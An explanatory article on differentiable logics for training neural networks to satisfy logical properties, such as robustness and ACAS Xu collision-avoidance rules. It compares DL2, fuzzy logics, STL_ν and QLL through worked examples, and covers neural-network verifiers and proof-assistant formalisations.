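# Differentiable logics: training neural networks to satisfy logical properties, and checking the logics in proof assistants

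## What does it mean to train a network to satisfy a logical property?

A differentiable logic is a formal language for statements about a neural network, together with a rule that turns each statement into a real-valued function. The function's value measures how close the statement is to being true, so training can improve that value with the same method that fits the network to data. Engineers want this because networks that do well on their data often break simple rules that people can state in advance, such as that a tiny change in the input must not change the output much.

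According to *Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial chapter for the specification language Vehicle, one of the first translations from propositional logic into a training objective dates from 2018, and Fischer and colleagues extended the approach to a fragment of first-order logic in 2019 with a system named DL2. Fuzzy logics, which are much older and allow a statement to be true to any degree between 0 and 1, also suit this purpose. Logicians have since begun to check the mathematics of these systems with proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only when every step follows.

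### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function f_θ that takes m numbers and returns n numbers. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and then applies a non-linear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, which are all the weights that training adjusts.

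Training measures error with a prediction loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output f_θ(x) and the answer y recorded in the data. Common choices are cross-entropy for sorting inputs into classes and mean squared error for estimating a quantity. The gradient of the loss contains the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

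This procedure works for any loss that has a usable gradient. Property-driven training uses it to minimise a weighted sum of the prediction loss and a logical loss that a differentiable logic derives from the property.

### What a property looks like

Most properties of interest have the form "for all x, P(x) implies S(x)". The precondition P selects the relevant inputs, and the postcondition S specifies what the network must do on them. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares this form to a Hoare triple, the standard way to specify an ordinary program by what holds before and after it runs. Both P and S can combine numerical comparisons using "and", "or" and "not". The variable x ranges over every point of a continuous space, while a data set covers only finitely many of them.

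ε-δ-robustness is the example that recurs most in this literature. Fix a sample v, say a photograph, and two small numbers ε and δ. The property is:

for all x, ‖x − v‖∞ ≤ ε implies ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ(v)‖∞ ≤ δ.

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate. The property holds if, for every image x whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixels of v by at most ε, each output differs from the corresponding output for v by at most δ. The inputs that meet the precondition form the ε-ball around v, which is a cube under this measure of distance.

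The formula doesn't include the correct answer for v, so a network that mistakes a shoe for a shirt, and consistently makes the same mistake for every nearby image, is perfectly robust in this sense. In *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish this property from classification robustness, which requires the correct label throughout the ball. They also cite earlier findings that training for one kind of robustness need not produce another.

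In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties in the study is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards our aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

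The Vehicle tutorial defines these conditions numerically. "Directly ahead" means a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead (the tutorial labels the distances as metres, but the networks use feet). "Moving towards" means that the intruder's heading is at least 3.10 radians, nearly opposite to ours, and that our speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. The postcondition requires at least one of the four turning advisories to score no higher than "clear of conflict".

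Here the precondition describes a fixed region of the input space, with no data point at its centre. The postcondition is also looser than in the robustness example, since any of the four turns satisfies it. Flinkow and colleagues consider this typical of controllers. Engineers want to forbid the unsafe action and leave the network otherwise unconstrained, because a rule that fixed the action in every situation would reduce the network to a conventional controller.

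### Why accuracy on data does not deliver such properties

One obstacle is that the training data may not contain the rule. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that identifies which faces of a die are visible in a picture. People know from the way dice are made that some combinations of faces are impossible, but training only on pictures and labels does not require the network to rule those combinations out on a blurred or altered image. Similarly, fitting the samples does not require the network's answers to stay the same within some distance of each sample. The engineer adds that requirement, called robustness.

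Flinkow and colleagues (2025) report a case where the mismatch is large. They trained a small network to steer a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass, with outputs between 0.181 and 0.193. After ordinary training, its typical error was about 0.00036, or 3% of that range. They also wanted the output to stay between 0.184 and 0.19 whenever the drone was close to its intended path and at a suitable pitch angle. At random points in that region, the network met this requirement only 23% of the time. Some of those points may be unlike anything in the data, because position, speed and rotation vary independently there but not in a real flight. The requirement still covers those points, and low error on recorded flights did not ensure that the network would satisfy it.

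The other obstacle is that testing finitely many inputs cannot guarantee how the network behaves on the inputs between them. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a map of the advice that ACAS Xu gives in a head-on encounter. The map looks orderly, but it comes from a finite set of inputs, and the network could give wrong advice for an input between two of them.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network that classified 99.30% of test images correctly. They then tested ε-δ-robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. When they drew one random point from the ball around each test image, the property held at 85.64% of the points. When they used projected gradient descent, a search that follows the gradient towards a violation without leaving the ball, it held at 0.49%. These figures depend heavily on the choice of ε and δ, which was demanding because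 pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The radius matters for other networks too. In Vehicle's tutorial, a small classifier of clothing images is confirmed robust around 413 of 500 images at the smallest ε tried and around none at the largest. But both MNIST percentages describe the same network and the same balls, so random testing missed violations around most of the images.

### Training, verifying, and proving theorems about the logic

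Three activities in this field go by similar words, and it is easy to credit one with the results of another.

Training a network to satisfy a property adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the logical loss at certain inputs. Afterwards, we know how the network does only on the inputs that have been tried. A low loss on them is encouraging about the rest of the region but doesn't prove that the property holds there. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) write that loss-based methods provide almost no guarantees.

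Verification does not change θ. A verifier is a program that takes the trained network and a property, and tries to determine whether any input satisfies P but violates S. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds over the whole region. If it finds one, engineers can inspect that counterexample. The verifier may also run out of time before it does either.

A theorem about a differentiable logic describes the logic rather than any particular network. It might state that in a given logic the value of "A and B" always improves when the value of A improves. Such a result shows whether the loss will give training a sensible signal, but not whether any network trained with that loss satisfies the desired property. Affeldt and colleagues state explicitly that their computer-checked account of the logics does not directly formalise neural networks.

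Much of the interest in training comes from how much computation verification takes. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, searches for a violation of the property. The weighted sums in a network are linear and easy to handle, but each ReLU has two cases, depending on whether its input is positive or negative. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so trying every combination would mean solving up to 2^300 linear problems. Reluplex delays choosing a case for each ReLU until it has to, and for most ReLUs it never has to. The general problem is NP-complete, so any known method will be too slow to use on some networks.

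Reluplex proved the head-on rule for all 42 networks to which it applies, out of 45, in just under eight hours of total computing time. Checking another property exceeded the time limit on four networks. A third property failed on a network whose inconsistency had already shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain it. A further property failed on 35 networks because they have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the property, and a verifier can only check a network against the property as written.

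Vehicle's tutorial uses Marabou, a later verifier that grew out of Reluplex, to check the head-on rule on one of the three networks that the original property leaves out. Marabou returns a counterexample with a distance of 1,799.99 and a heading of 3.099997. The heading is slightly below the required 3.10, presumably because of rounding, so the printed point falls just outside the precondition. Katz and colleagues had anticipated the general problem of rounding errors and listed exact arithmetic and independently checkable proofs as future work.

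Marabou is one of over a hundred such programs, according to Vehicle's *Introduction*. Some track the set of outputs that a region of inputs can reach, while others, such as α,β-CROWN, propagate upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. Some are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to confirm a true property.

### One specification for both jobs

Flinkow and colleagues describe a loop of verification and retraining, which they call "continuous verification". An engineer states the property once, and a verifier checks whether the current network satisfies it. If the network fails, a differentiable logic turns the same formula into a loss, training with that loss produces new parameters, and the verifier runs again. The loop is not guaranteed to end in a proof, because the retrained network may fail too or the verifier may time out.

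Using a single formula for training and verification matters because someone who writes the loss by hand can easily train for a slightly different property from the one the verifier checks. Affeldt and colleagues cite earlier work that found major discrepancies of this kind. For example, standard adversarial training targets one particular notion of robustness, even if the specification uses a different one.

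Vehicle automates the translation. From one specification, it can generate loss functions for the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, queries for Marabou, and definitions for the proof assistant Agda. The ACAS Xu networks expect rescaled inputs, but engineers think in distances and angles, and this mismatch can cause errors. Vehicle therefore lets engineers write the rule in ordinary units, along with the conversion.

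The link to Agda lets users reason about the larger system that contains the network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, verified a simulated car in this way. An automatic verifier established a property of the neural controller, and a proof in Agda used that property to show that the car is safe. The authors call the example a toy scenario, and real driving would involve far more complicated dynamics.

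### Why use a proof assistant?

A proof assistant such as Rocq (until recently called Coq), Isabelle/HOL or Agda checks mathematics written in a formal language. The user supplies the definitions, the theorem and the argument. The program checks every inference and rejects the proof if a case is missing or a step does not follow. It can fill in some routine parts, such as certain chains of inequalities, but people still have to find most of the proof. A verifier, by contrast, works automatically but only on a much narrower kind of question.

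Pen-and-paper proofs about these logics have been unreliable, even though the logics are small. The proofs break into many cases, with minima, maxima and exponentials that behave differently on either side of zero, and it is easy to accept some cases without checking them. Affeldt and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by members of their group had an overwhelming number of cases and contained errors, including one in a rescaling step that had seemed too obvious to need a proof.

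Checking the translation also has a practical motive, because a tool like Vehicle applies it automatically and its users will seldom inspect the resulting loss. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, present their work as a step towards tools whose translation people can trust. They chose Coq because it had long been used for work on logics and programming languages, and because its Mathematical Components libraries cover the algebra and calculus that these proofs need. A checked theorem applies to the loss that a training program computes only if the program implements the same formulas as the Coq definitions.

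## How does a differentiable logic turn a formula into a loss?

A differentiable logic translates a formula from its innermost parts outwards. A comparison between two numbers becomes a real value that depends on how far the comparison is from holding. Each connective ("and", "or", "not", "implies") becomes an operation on the values of its parts, so a formula of any size becomes one number. The chain rule then gives the gradient of that number with respect to the network's parameters, working back through the connectives, the comparisons and the network's outputs.

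A small example can go through every logic. Suppose that a network returns three outputs, y0 = 1.0, y1 = 1.5 and y2 = 3.0, and that the property is:

y1 ≤ y0 and y2 ≤ y0.

The formula requires output 0 to be the largest, as it should be when class 0 is correct. Both comparisons are false, the first by 0.5 and the second by 2.0. In ordinary logic the formula is simply false, and it would still be false if the gaps were a hundred times smaller, so its truth value provides no useful gradient for training. Each differentiable logic returns a number that depends on the gaps. The logics differ in the number they return and in which outputs training would change.

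### One syntax, several interpretations

These logics came from separate research communities, each with its own notation. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* that the logics differed even on a toy language with only variables and "and". The logics used different ranges of values, and one replaced the two-place "and" with an operation on a whole list. None could formally express robustness, which needs functions on vectors and a "for all" over a continuous space.

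This approach separates the syntax of a property from its interpretation. The syntax defines which expressions are well-formed, and an interpretation function, written ⟦·⟧, assigns a value to each of them. An engineer can therefore switch to a different logic by changing the interpretation function, without rewriting the property.

Formulas are written in a typed language, where every expression is a truth value, a real number, a vector of a stated length, a position in such a vector, or a function between these. Expressions can do arithmetic, compare numbers, look up a component of a vector, apply a network, and combine statements with connectives and quantifiers. To state robustness for images of 784 pixels, Ślusarz and colleagues define a helper called "bounded", which takes two images and a number a and requires the difference at each of the 784 positions to lie between −a and a. The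 robustness formula uses "bounded" twice, with a = ε for the inputs and a = δ for the outputs.

Types let a program reject some mistakes before training starts, such as a request for the 785th pixel. The printed example contains such a mistake, because it applies the 784-pixel helper to the network's outputs, although the paper later gives the network ten outputs.

Most of a formula is interpreted the same way in every logic. A real number stands for itself, "+" for addition, and the name f for the network. Only the range of truth values, the comparisons and the connectives have to be defined by each logic. "For all" over a finite set, such as the pixel positions, is a long "and". "For all" over a continuous space depends on the input where the rest of the formula has its worst value, and finding that input is a separate search problem.

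The Vehicle tool works the same way. Its documentation page *Differentiable Logics* describes a logic as a record with thirteen entries: a value for true, a value for false, six comparisons, negation, and two versions each of "and" and "or", one for pairs and one for whole arrays. Users can supply their own logic by filling in this record, without changing their specification.

### DL2: addition and multiplication

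Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built their system both for training networks and for searching for inputs that meet a list of conditions, such as an image that two networks classify differently. Both tasks minimise a loss. They wanted one that is never negative and that equals 0 exactly when the property holds. Their rules for the loss L are:

- L(s ≤ t) = max(s − t, 0)
- L(s ≠ t) = ξ if s = t, and 0 otherwise, where ξ is a positive constant
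- L(A and B) = L(A) + L(B)
- L(A or B) = L(A) × L(B)

"s = t" is shorthand for "s ≤ t and t ≤ s", so its loss is the distance between s and t. "s < t" is shorthand for "s ≤ t and s ≠ t".

In the example, the two comparisons have losses of 0.5 and 2.0, so the whole property has a loss of 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5. With "or" in place of "and", the loss would be 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. A sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only when all of them are 0, and a product is 0 when at least one factor is 0. The loss of a compound formula is therefore 0 exactly when the formula is true. Fischer and colleagues state this as a theorem about the formula's value at particular inputs and parameters, not over a whole region.

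DL2's operations were chosen partly to avoid losses that can go flat. The DL2 paper compares them with probabilistic soft logic, an older method for values between 0 and 1. For example, suppose two such numbers, x0 and x1, must both equal 1. Probabilistic soft logic yields max(x0 + x1 − 1, 0), which is 0 at x0 = x1 = 0.2 and remains 0 after any small change, so an optimiser that starts there has no direction to follow. DL2 instead adds the distances of x0 and x1 from 1, and gradient descent on this sum raises both numbers.

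DL2 has no numerical operation for "not", and one would be hard to add. When t = 5, the loss of "s ≤ t" is 0 both for s = 4.99 and for s = 0. The negated statement is almost true in the first case and far from true in the second, but any function of the loss would give both cases the same value.

Fischer and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula before they translate it. "Not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s". "Not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" becomes "(not A) and (not B)". Repeating these steps moves every "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, where the first step removes it. The negation of the example property becomes "y0 < y1 or y0 < y2". Both comparisons have a loss of 0, and so does the disjunction. This is correct because the original property is false.

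"P implies S" means "(not P) or S" in ordinary logic, so its loss is the loss of "not P" multiplied by the loss of S.

Papers on DL2 use opposite signs for its truth values. Ślusarz and colleagues reversed the original sign so that larger values mean truer, as in the other logics. Truth values then run from −∞ to 0, and the example has the value −2.5. "Or" becomes −(a × b), because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Affeldt and colleagues keep this reversed form, but they write DL2's addition as ⊙ and reserve ∧ for the minimum, whereas Fischer and colleagues used ∧ for the addition. In their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues keep DL2's original range from 0 to ∞ and reverse STL_ν instead, because training minimises the loss.

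The sign makes no difference to the result as long as a program consistently minimises the original form or maximises the reversed one. The sample logic in Vehicle's documentation mixes the two. It mostly follows the original DL2, with 0 for true, addition for "and" and multiplication for "or". But its entry for "equal" is minus the distance between the two numbers, and its entry for "not equal" is plus that distance, which suits a logic where larger means truer. Minimising the "equal" entry would drive apart two numbers that are meant to be equal. The sample also defines "not" as 1/x, which is undefined at 0, the loss of a true statement.

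### Four fuzzy logics

In fuzzy logics, 0 means completely false and 1 completely true. Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic go back about a century, and Yager published his family of operations in 1980. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) examines which of these operations work well with gradient descent.

In their running example, a network looks at an unlabelled picture of two objects. It is 0.9 confident that the first object is a chair and 0.95 confident that the second is part of the first. For the second object, it gives "cushion" a confidence of 0.5 and "armrest" 0.1. People know that, in this simplified world, the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. With product logic, that rule has a truth value of 0.612 on this picture. The truth value has its largest derivative with respect to the "cushion" confidence, so training on the rule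 mainly raises the network's confidence that the second object is a cushion.

Fuzzy logic interprets "and" by a t-norm. This is a function T that takes two values between 0 and 1 and returns a third. It must satisfy four conditions: the order of the inputs does not matter, the grouping of repeated "and"s does not matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and T(1, a) = a. Each t-norm has a partner for "or", the t-conorm, equal to 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). The four logics use these pairs:

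| Logic | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) |

Yager's logic has a parameter r, which is at least 1 here. At r = 1 its formulas are the same as Łukasiewicz's, and as r grows they approach Gödel's minimum and maximum.

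In the chair example, the network's outputs are already truth values. Properties such as robustness compare arbitrary real numbers, and fuzzy logic had no standard rule for that, so Ślusarz and colleagues added one. For Gödel logic they give "s ≤ t" the value

1 − max((s − t)/(s + t), 0),

which measures the violation relative to the size of the two numbers. Affeldt and colleagues apply the same scaled comparison to all four fuzzy logics. The first comparison in the example gets 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8, and the second gets 1 − 2.0/4.0 = 0.5.

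The first comparison's truth value, 0.8, falls short of 1 by 0.2, and the second's, 0.5, falls short by 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic adds these shortfalls to get 0.7, subtracts the sum from 1, and returns 0.3. Gödel logic subtracts only the larger shortfall and returns 0.5. Yager's logic with r = 2 subtracts the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.04 + 0.25) ≈ 0.54, and returns about 0.46. Product logic multiplies the two truth values and returns 0.4.

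The scaled comparison is reliable only when both numbers are positive. If both are negative, their sum is negative and the fraction changes sign. The false statement "−1 ≤ −3" gets the value 1, and the true statement "−3 ≤ −1" gets 0.5. Affeldt and colleagues add a lower limit of 0 and a special case that returns 1 when the two numbers sum to 0, where the formula would divide by zero. This special case makes "3 ≤ −3" completely true. A classifier's raw outputs are often negative, so anyone who applies this rule to them has to shift or rescale them first.

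For "not", van Krieken and colleagues use 1 − a throughout. For "implies" they describe two constructions. The first is the classical "(not a) or c". The second takes the largest b for which the t-norm of a and b is no greater than c. It returns 1 whenever a ≤ c, and otherwise the value in the last column:

| Logic | (not a) or c | Largest b, when a > c |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(1 − a, c) | c |
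| Product | 1 − a + a × c | c/a |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 − a + c |
| Yager | min(((1 − a)^r + c^r)^(1/r), 1) | 1 − ((1 − c)^r − (1 − a)^r)^(1/r) |

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.5, product logic gives 0.6 by the first construction and 0.625 by the second. The values are close, but the gradients can differ greatly. In Gödel logic the second construction returns c, so a gets no gradient and training can only raise c.

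Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate the problem with the rule that all ravens are black. If a network reports a raven that is not black, training can raise its confidence in "black" or lower its confidence in "raven". Lowering "raven" is usually the better correction because there are far more non-black things that are not ravens than there are ravens. However, training with Gödel's second implication can never lower the network's confidence in "raven".

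The choice of implication also affects "not". Affeldt and colleagues follow the algebraic tradition and define "not a" as "a implies false", using the second construction. In Gödel and product logic, this gives 1 when a is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise. "Not 0.5" is then 0, whereas van Krieken and colleagues would get 0.5, and the derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump. This version is useful in proofs but useless for gradient descent. Two papers that both use "product logic" can therefore have different losses for any formula that contains a negation.

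### STL_ν: a weighted average

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) is about robots rather than classifiers. Its tasks are written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on a signal over time, such as "visit both regions at least once every four seconds". Earlier researchers had given each STL statement a number that is at least 0 when the statement holds and negative when it fails. To calculate it, they changed the sign for "not" and took the minimum for "and".

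The minimum depends only on the worst conjunct, so a robot's score doesn't change when it improves any other conjunct. Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted the score to reflect such improvements, a requirement they named shadow-lifting. The logic STL_ν uses their "and" and "not" but omits the temporal operators.

In STL_ν a comparison "s ≤ t" has the value t − s, which is the margin by which it holds. To combine several margins a1, …, aM with "and", let m be the smallest of them, and let d_i = (a_i − m)/m be the distance of each margin from the smallest, relative to m. The conjunction is then

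- Σ m·e^(d_i)·e^(ν·d_i) / Σ e^(ν·d_i), if m is negative
- Σ a_i·e^(−ν·d_i) / Σ e^(−ν·d_i), if m is positive
- 0, if m is 0.

Both fractions are weighted averages. The smallest margin always has weight 1, and a larger margin has less weight the further it is from the smallest. The positive number ν controls how quickly the weights fall.

When m is negative, the formula replaces each margin a_i with m·e^(d_i) before averaging. This value is always negative and lies between m and a_i. Without the replacement, enough large positive margins could outweigh a violation and make a false conjunction look true.

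The margins in the example are −0.5 and −2.0, so m = −2.0. The relative distances are d_1 = −0.75 and d_2 = 0. The first margin becomes −2.0 × e^(−0.75) ≈ −0.94, and the second stays at −2.0. With ν = 1, their weights are about 0.47 and 1, so the weighted average is (−0.94 × 0.47 − 2.0)/1.47 ≈ −1.66.

A larger ν brings the result closer to the minimum. The same margins give about −1.90 at ν = 3 and −2.00 at ν = 10. Affeldt and colleagues treat the limit as a separate logic, STL_∞, in which "and" is the minimum.

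De Morgan's laws give "or" by reversing the signs of the inputs, applying "and", and reversing the sign of the result. Varnai and Dimarogonas did not define implication. Ślusarz and colleagues build it from "not" and "or".

The operation has to take the whole list of conjuncts at once, because grouping changes the result. With ν = 1, combining the margins −0.5, −2.0 and −2.0 together gives about −1.80, while combining the first two and then combining that result with the third gives about −1.86. This is why the common syntax has a separate "and" for lists.

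Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their formula on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions. They ran the learning algorithm 25 times for each setting with ν = 3. In successful runs, the new formula reached a satisfactory solution 20–25% faster than the minimum. But without initial guidance, only 60% of runs with the new formula found a feasible solution, compared with 84% for the minimum. Their algorithm tries random variations of the robot's controller instead of computing a gradient, so the test does not show how well the formula would work as a loss for training a classifier.

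### The same property in every logic

The table collects the results, along with the values that the formula would have if it used "or".

| Logic | Range | True | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 (original sign) | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Gödel | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Yager, r = 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
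| STL_ν, ν = 1 | −∞ to ∞ | 0 or more | −1.66 | −0.57 |

Values in different rows can't be meaningfully compared, so 0.5 in Gödel logic is neither better nor worse than a loss of 2.5 in DL2. The values also change differently when the network's outputs are scaled. If all three outputs were ten times larger, the DL2 loss would rise to 25 and the STL_ν value would fall to about −16.6, but the fuzzy values would stay the same because the scaled comparison cancels the factor.

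Łukasiewicz logic gives the "or" version the value 1, completely true, although both comparisons are false. It adds their partial truth values, 0.8 and 0.5, and caps the sum at 1. This is a failure of adequacy, the agreement between a formula's value and its ordinary true-or-false reading. Because the value is already at its maximum, the statement would provide no gradient for training.

### Which outputs would training change first?

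A logic affects training through its derivatives, including the derivative of "and" with respect to the value of each comparison. In DL2, "and" is a sum, so this derivative is 1 for each comparison that is false. In Gödel logic, it is 1 for the less true comparison, y2 ≤ y0, and 0 for the other. In product logic, the derivative for each comparison is the truth value of the other, so it is 0.5 for y1 ≤ y0 and 0.8 for y2 ≤ y0.

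The chain rule then multiplies these numbers by the derivatives of the comparisons. The table shows how strongly each logic pushes each output, in the direction that improves the property:

| Logic | y0 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | up 2 | down 1 | down 1 |
| Gödel | up 0.375 | no change | down 0.125 |
| Product | up 0.54 | down 0.16 | down 0.10 |

Only the proportions within a row matter, since the engineer chooses the overall weight of the logical loss. All three logics push y0 the hardest. DL2 does so because y0 appears in both comparisons, and Gödel logic does so because the scaled comparison is more sensitive to the smaller of its two numbers.

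Product logic gives more weight to the badly violated comparison, 0.8 against 0.5, but it still pushes y1 down harder than y2. This is again because the slope of the scaled comparison flattens as the numbers grow. The rule for comparisons can therefore reverse the priority set by the rule for "and".

Suppose training could move the three outputs freely in very small steps. With DL2, y0 would rise and y1 and y2 would fall until y0 and y1 met at about 1.33. The first comparison would then hold and stop contributing to the loss. After that, y0 and y2 would approach each other at equal speed and meet at about 2.08. Gödel logic would raise y0 and lower y2 until they met at about 2.24, without changing y1. The first comparison would still hold once y0 had passed 1.5.

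The minimum does no harm here because both comparisons involve the output y0, so repairing the worse one also repairs the other. If they had no output in common, training would have to repair them in turn.

Training changes the outputs only through the parameters θ, and most parameters affect all three outputs. An update aimed at changing only y0 will therefore usually change y1 and y2 too. The prediction loss also contributes to each update, and the derivatives in the table show only the logic's contribution.

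Product logic can also give the weakest signal where the property is furthest from true. If both comparisons in the example had a truth value of 0.1, both derivatives would also be 0.1. Van Krieken and colleagues do not consider this a sensible way to learn. When the outermost operation in a formula is a long "and", they recommend taking the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum. The derivative for a comparison with truth value a is then 1/a, or 10 when a is 0.1. The logarithm strengthens the signal without changing the ratio between the derivatives.

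In STL_ν with ν = 1, the derivatives are about 0.04 for y1 ≤ y0 and 0.82 for y2 ≤ y0, so the less violated comparison receives a weak signal. At ν = 3, the value used in the robot experiment, the derivative for y1 ≤ y0 is about −0.09. Moving that comparison's margin from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers the conjunction's value from −1.899 to −1.908, so training would make the comparison slightly worse to raise the conjunction's value. Varnai and Dimarogonas knew that the value of their formula could fall when a conjunct improves, and they accepted this to obtain other properties.

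These figures come from differentiating the definition directly. The derivative printed in Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof lacks a term. For two equal conjuncts it gives (2 + ν)/4, while the definition gives 1/2, which they also obtain elsewhere in the proof. The error does not affect their theorem, because they use the printed expression to find a limit that is 0 with or without the missing term, but a program that copied the expression would train with the wrong gradient.

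## Why can parts of a property be left out of the loss?

The rules in the previous section can translate a whole implication, but training programs usually translate only half of it. For a property of the form "for all x, P(x) implies S(x)", they try to

minimise over θ the maximum, over every x that satisfies P, of L_S(x, θ).

Here L_S is the loss that a differentiable logic gives to the postcondition S. The precondition P has no loss term and only sets the region in which the program searches for the worst input. Affeldt and colleagues present this as the way to train for such a property and credit the DL2 paper. The formula is for logics in which lower values are truer. In a logic where higher values are truer, the program searches for the minimum over x and adjusts θ to raise it.

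### From an implication to a restricted search

For ε-δ-robustness around a photograph v with ε = 0.1, an input at distance 0.5 from v does not satisfy the precondition. The implication is therefore true for that input whatever the network returns, so training has nothing to correct there.

At an input within 0.1 of v, the precondition P is true, so the implication has the same truth value as S. The property therefore holds exactly when S holds at every point of the ball. In DL2, a loss of 0 means that a formula is true, so this is equivalent to the largest loss of S over the ball being 0. A program can usually only estimate that maximum. If no input satisfies P, the property is true and the program has to drop the term, because there are no points to take a maximum over.

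The precondition's derivative with respect to every parameter in θ is also 0, because the distance between x and v depends on their pixels and not on the network's weights. The same is true of any precondition that does not involve the network, and in the general form that Affeldt and colleagues give, only S may involve it.

Finally, for many regions, a program can guarantee that x stays inside. For the ball, it checks each pixel separately. If a pixel is 0.5 in v and the search has moved it to 0.67 in x, the program sets it back to 0.6. This step is called projection, and it replaces any numerical measure of how nearly x satisfies P.

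Constraints trained without the search show why the region matters. Fischer and colleagues also trained networks with rules about pairs of training images, such as "if two images are closer than a given distance, the network's outputs for them must be similar". On MNIST, ordinary training already satisfied this rule in 97.9% of cases, probably because two images drawn at random are seldom close, so most pairs satisfy the rule trivially. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that several of DL2's rules about training images left little for the logical loss to improve.

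### What if the whole implication goes into the loss?

Let p and q be the truth values of P and S, between 0 and 1. One of product logic's two implications has the value 1 − p(1 − q). If p could only be 0 or 1, this formula would reproduce the restricted search, with the value q inside the region and 1 outside. But in a differentiable logic, p can also lie between 0 and 1.

The table applies the scaled comparison from the previous section to "the distance from v is at most 0.1", with an assumed truth value of 0.2 for S at each input.

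| Distance from v | p | 1 − p(1 − q) | Derivative with respect to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.2 |

The property doesn't constrain the network on the inputs in the last three rows, but training would still correct the network there. These inputs can also lead the search to the wrong input. Suppose the lowest truth value of S inside the ball is 0.9. The input at distance 0.3 gives the implication a value of 0.6, so a search for the lowest value would choose it over every point in the ball.

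The last column always equals p, so a partly true precondition weakens the correction to S in proportion. The effect grows with the number of conditions in P. A ball around an image of 784 pixels has 1,568 bounds, and product logic multiplies their truth values. If each were 0.999, p would be about 0.21, and the correction to S would be about a fifth of its normal size. The scaled comparison avoids this inside the ball because it gives a true comparison the value 1. A smooth comparison would still weaken the correction, because its value stays slightly below 1 near a bound.

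The derivatives worked out by van Krieken and colleagues show that other implications behave differently. At p = 0.1 and q = 0, where the precondition is nearly false, the derivative with respect to q is 0.1 for the formula above, 1 for Łukasiewicz logic, and 10 for the product implication, which returns q/p. The product implication therefore pushes S hardest where P is least true, which van Krieken and colleagues consider the opposite of sensible reasoning. With a restricted search, the choice of implication doesn't affect the result.

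DL2's loss for the whole implication has a different weakness: inside the ball, violations closer to the edge get less weight. DL2 multiplies the loss of S by the loss of "not P", which is ε − d for an input inside the ball at distance d from its centre. With ε = 0.1, a violation at the centre gets a weight of 0.1 and one at distance 0.09 gets 0.01, although either one breaks the property. Exactly on the edge, the weight jumps to DL2's constant ξ.

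In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues introduced in 2026, lower values are truer, and the value of "P implies S" is the value of S minus the value of P. At a fixed input, subtracting P does not change the gradient with respect to θ, but it does change which input is worst. If P has the value −2 and S has −1, both count as true because they are below 0, but the implication has the value −1 − (−2) = 1, which counts as false. Flinkow and colleagues avoid this in training by searching a ball around each sample and putting only the condition on the outputs into the loss.

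### How DL2 separates the region from the rest

To find a counterexample, DL2 looks for an input where "P and not S" has a loss of 0. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose raw score for the correct class y must stay above δ throughout a ball around x. The loss for a candidate z is

max(0, ‖x − z‖∞ − ε) + max(0, score_y(z) − δ).

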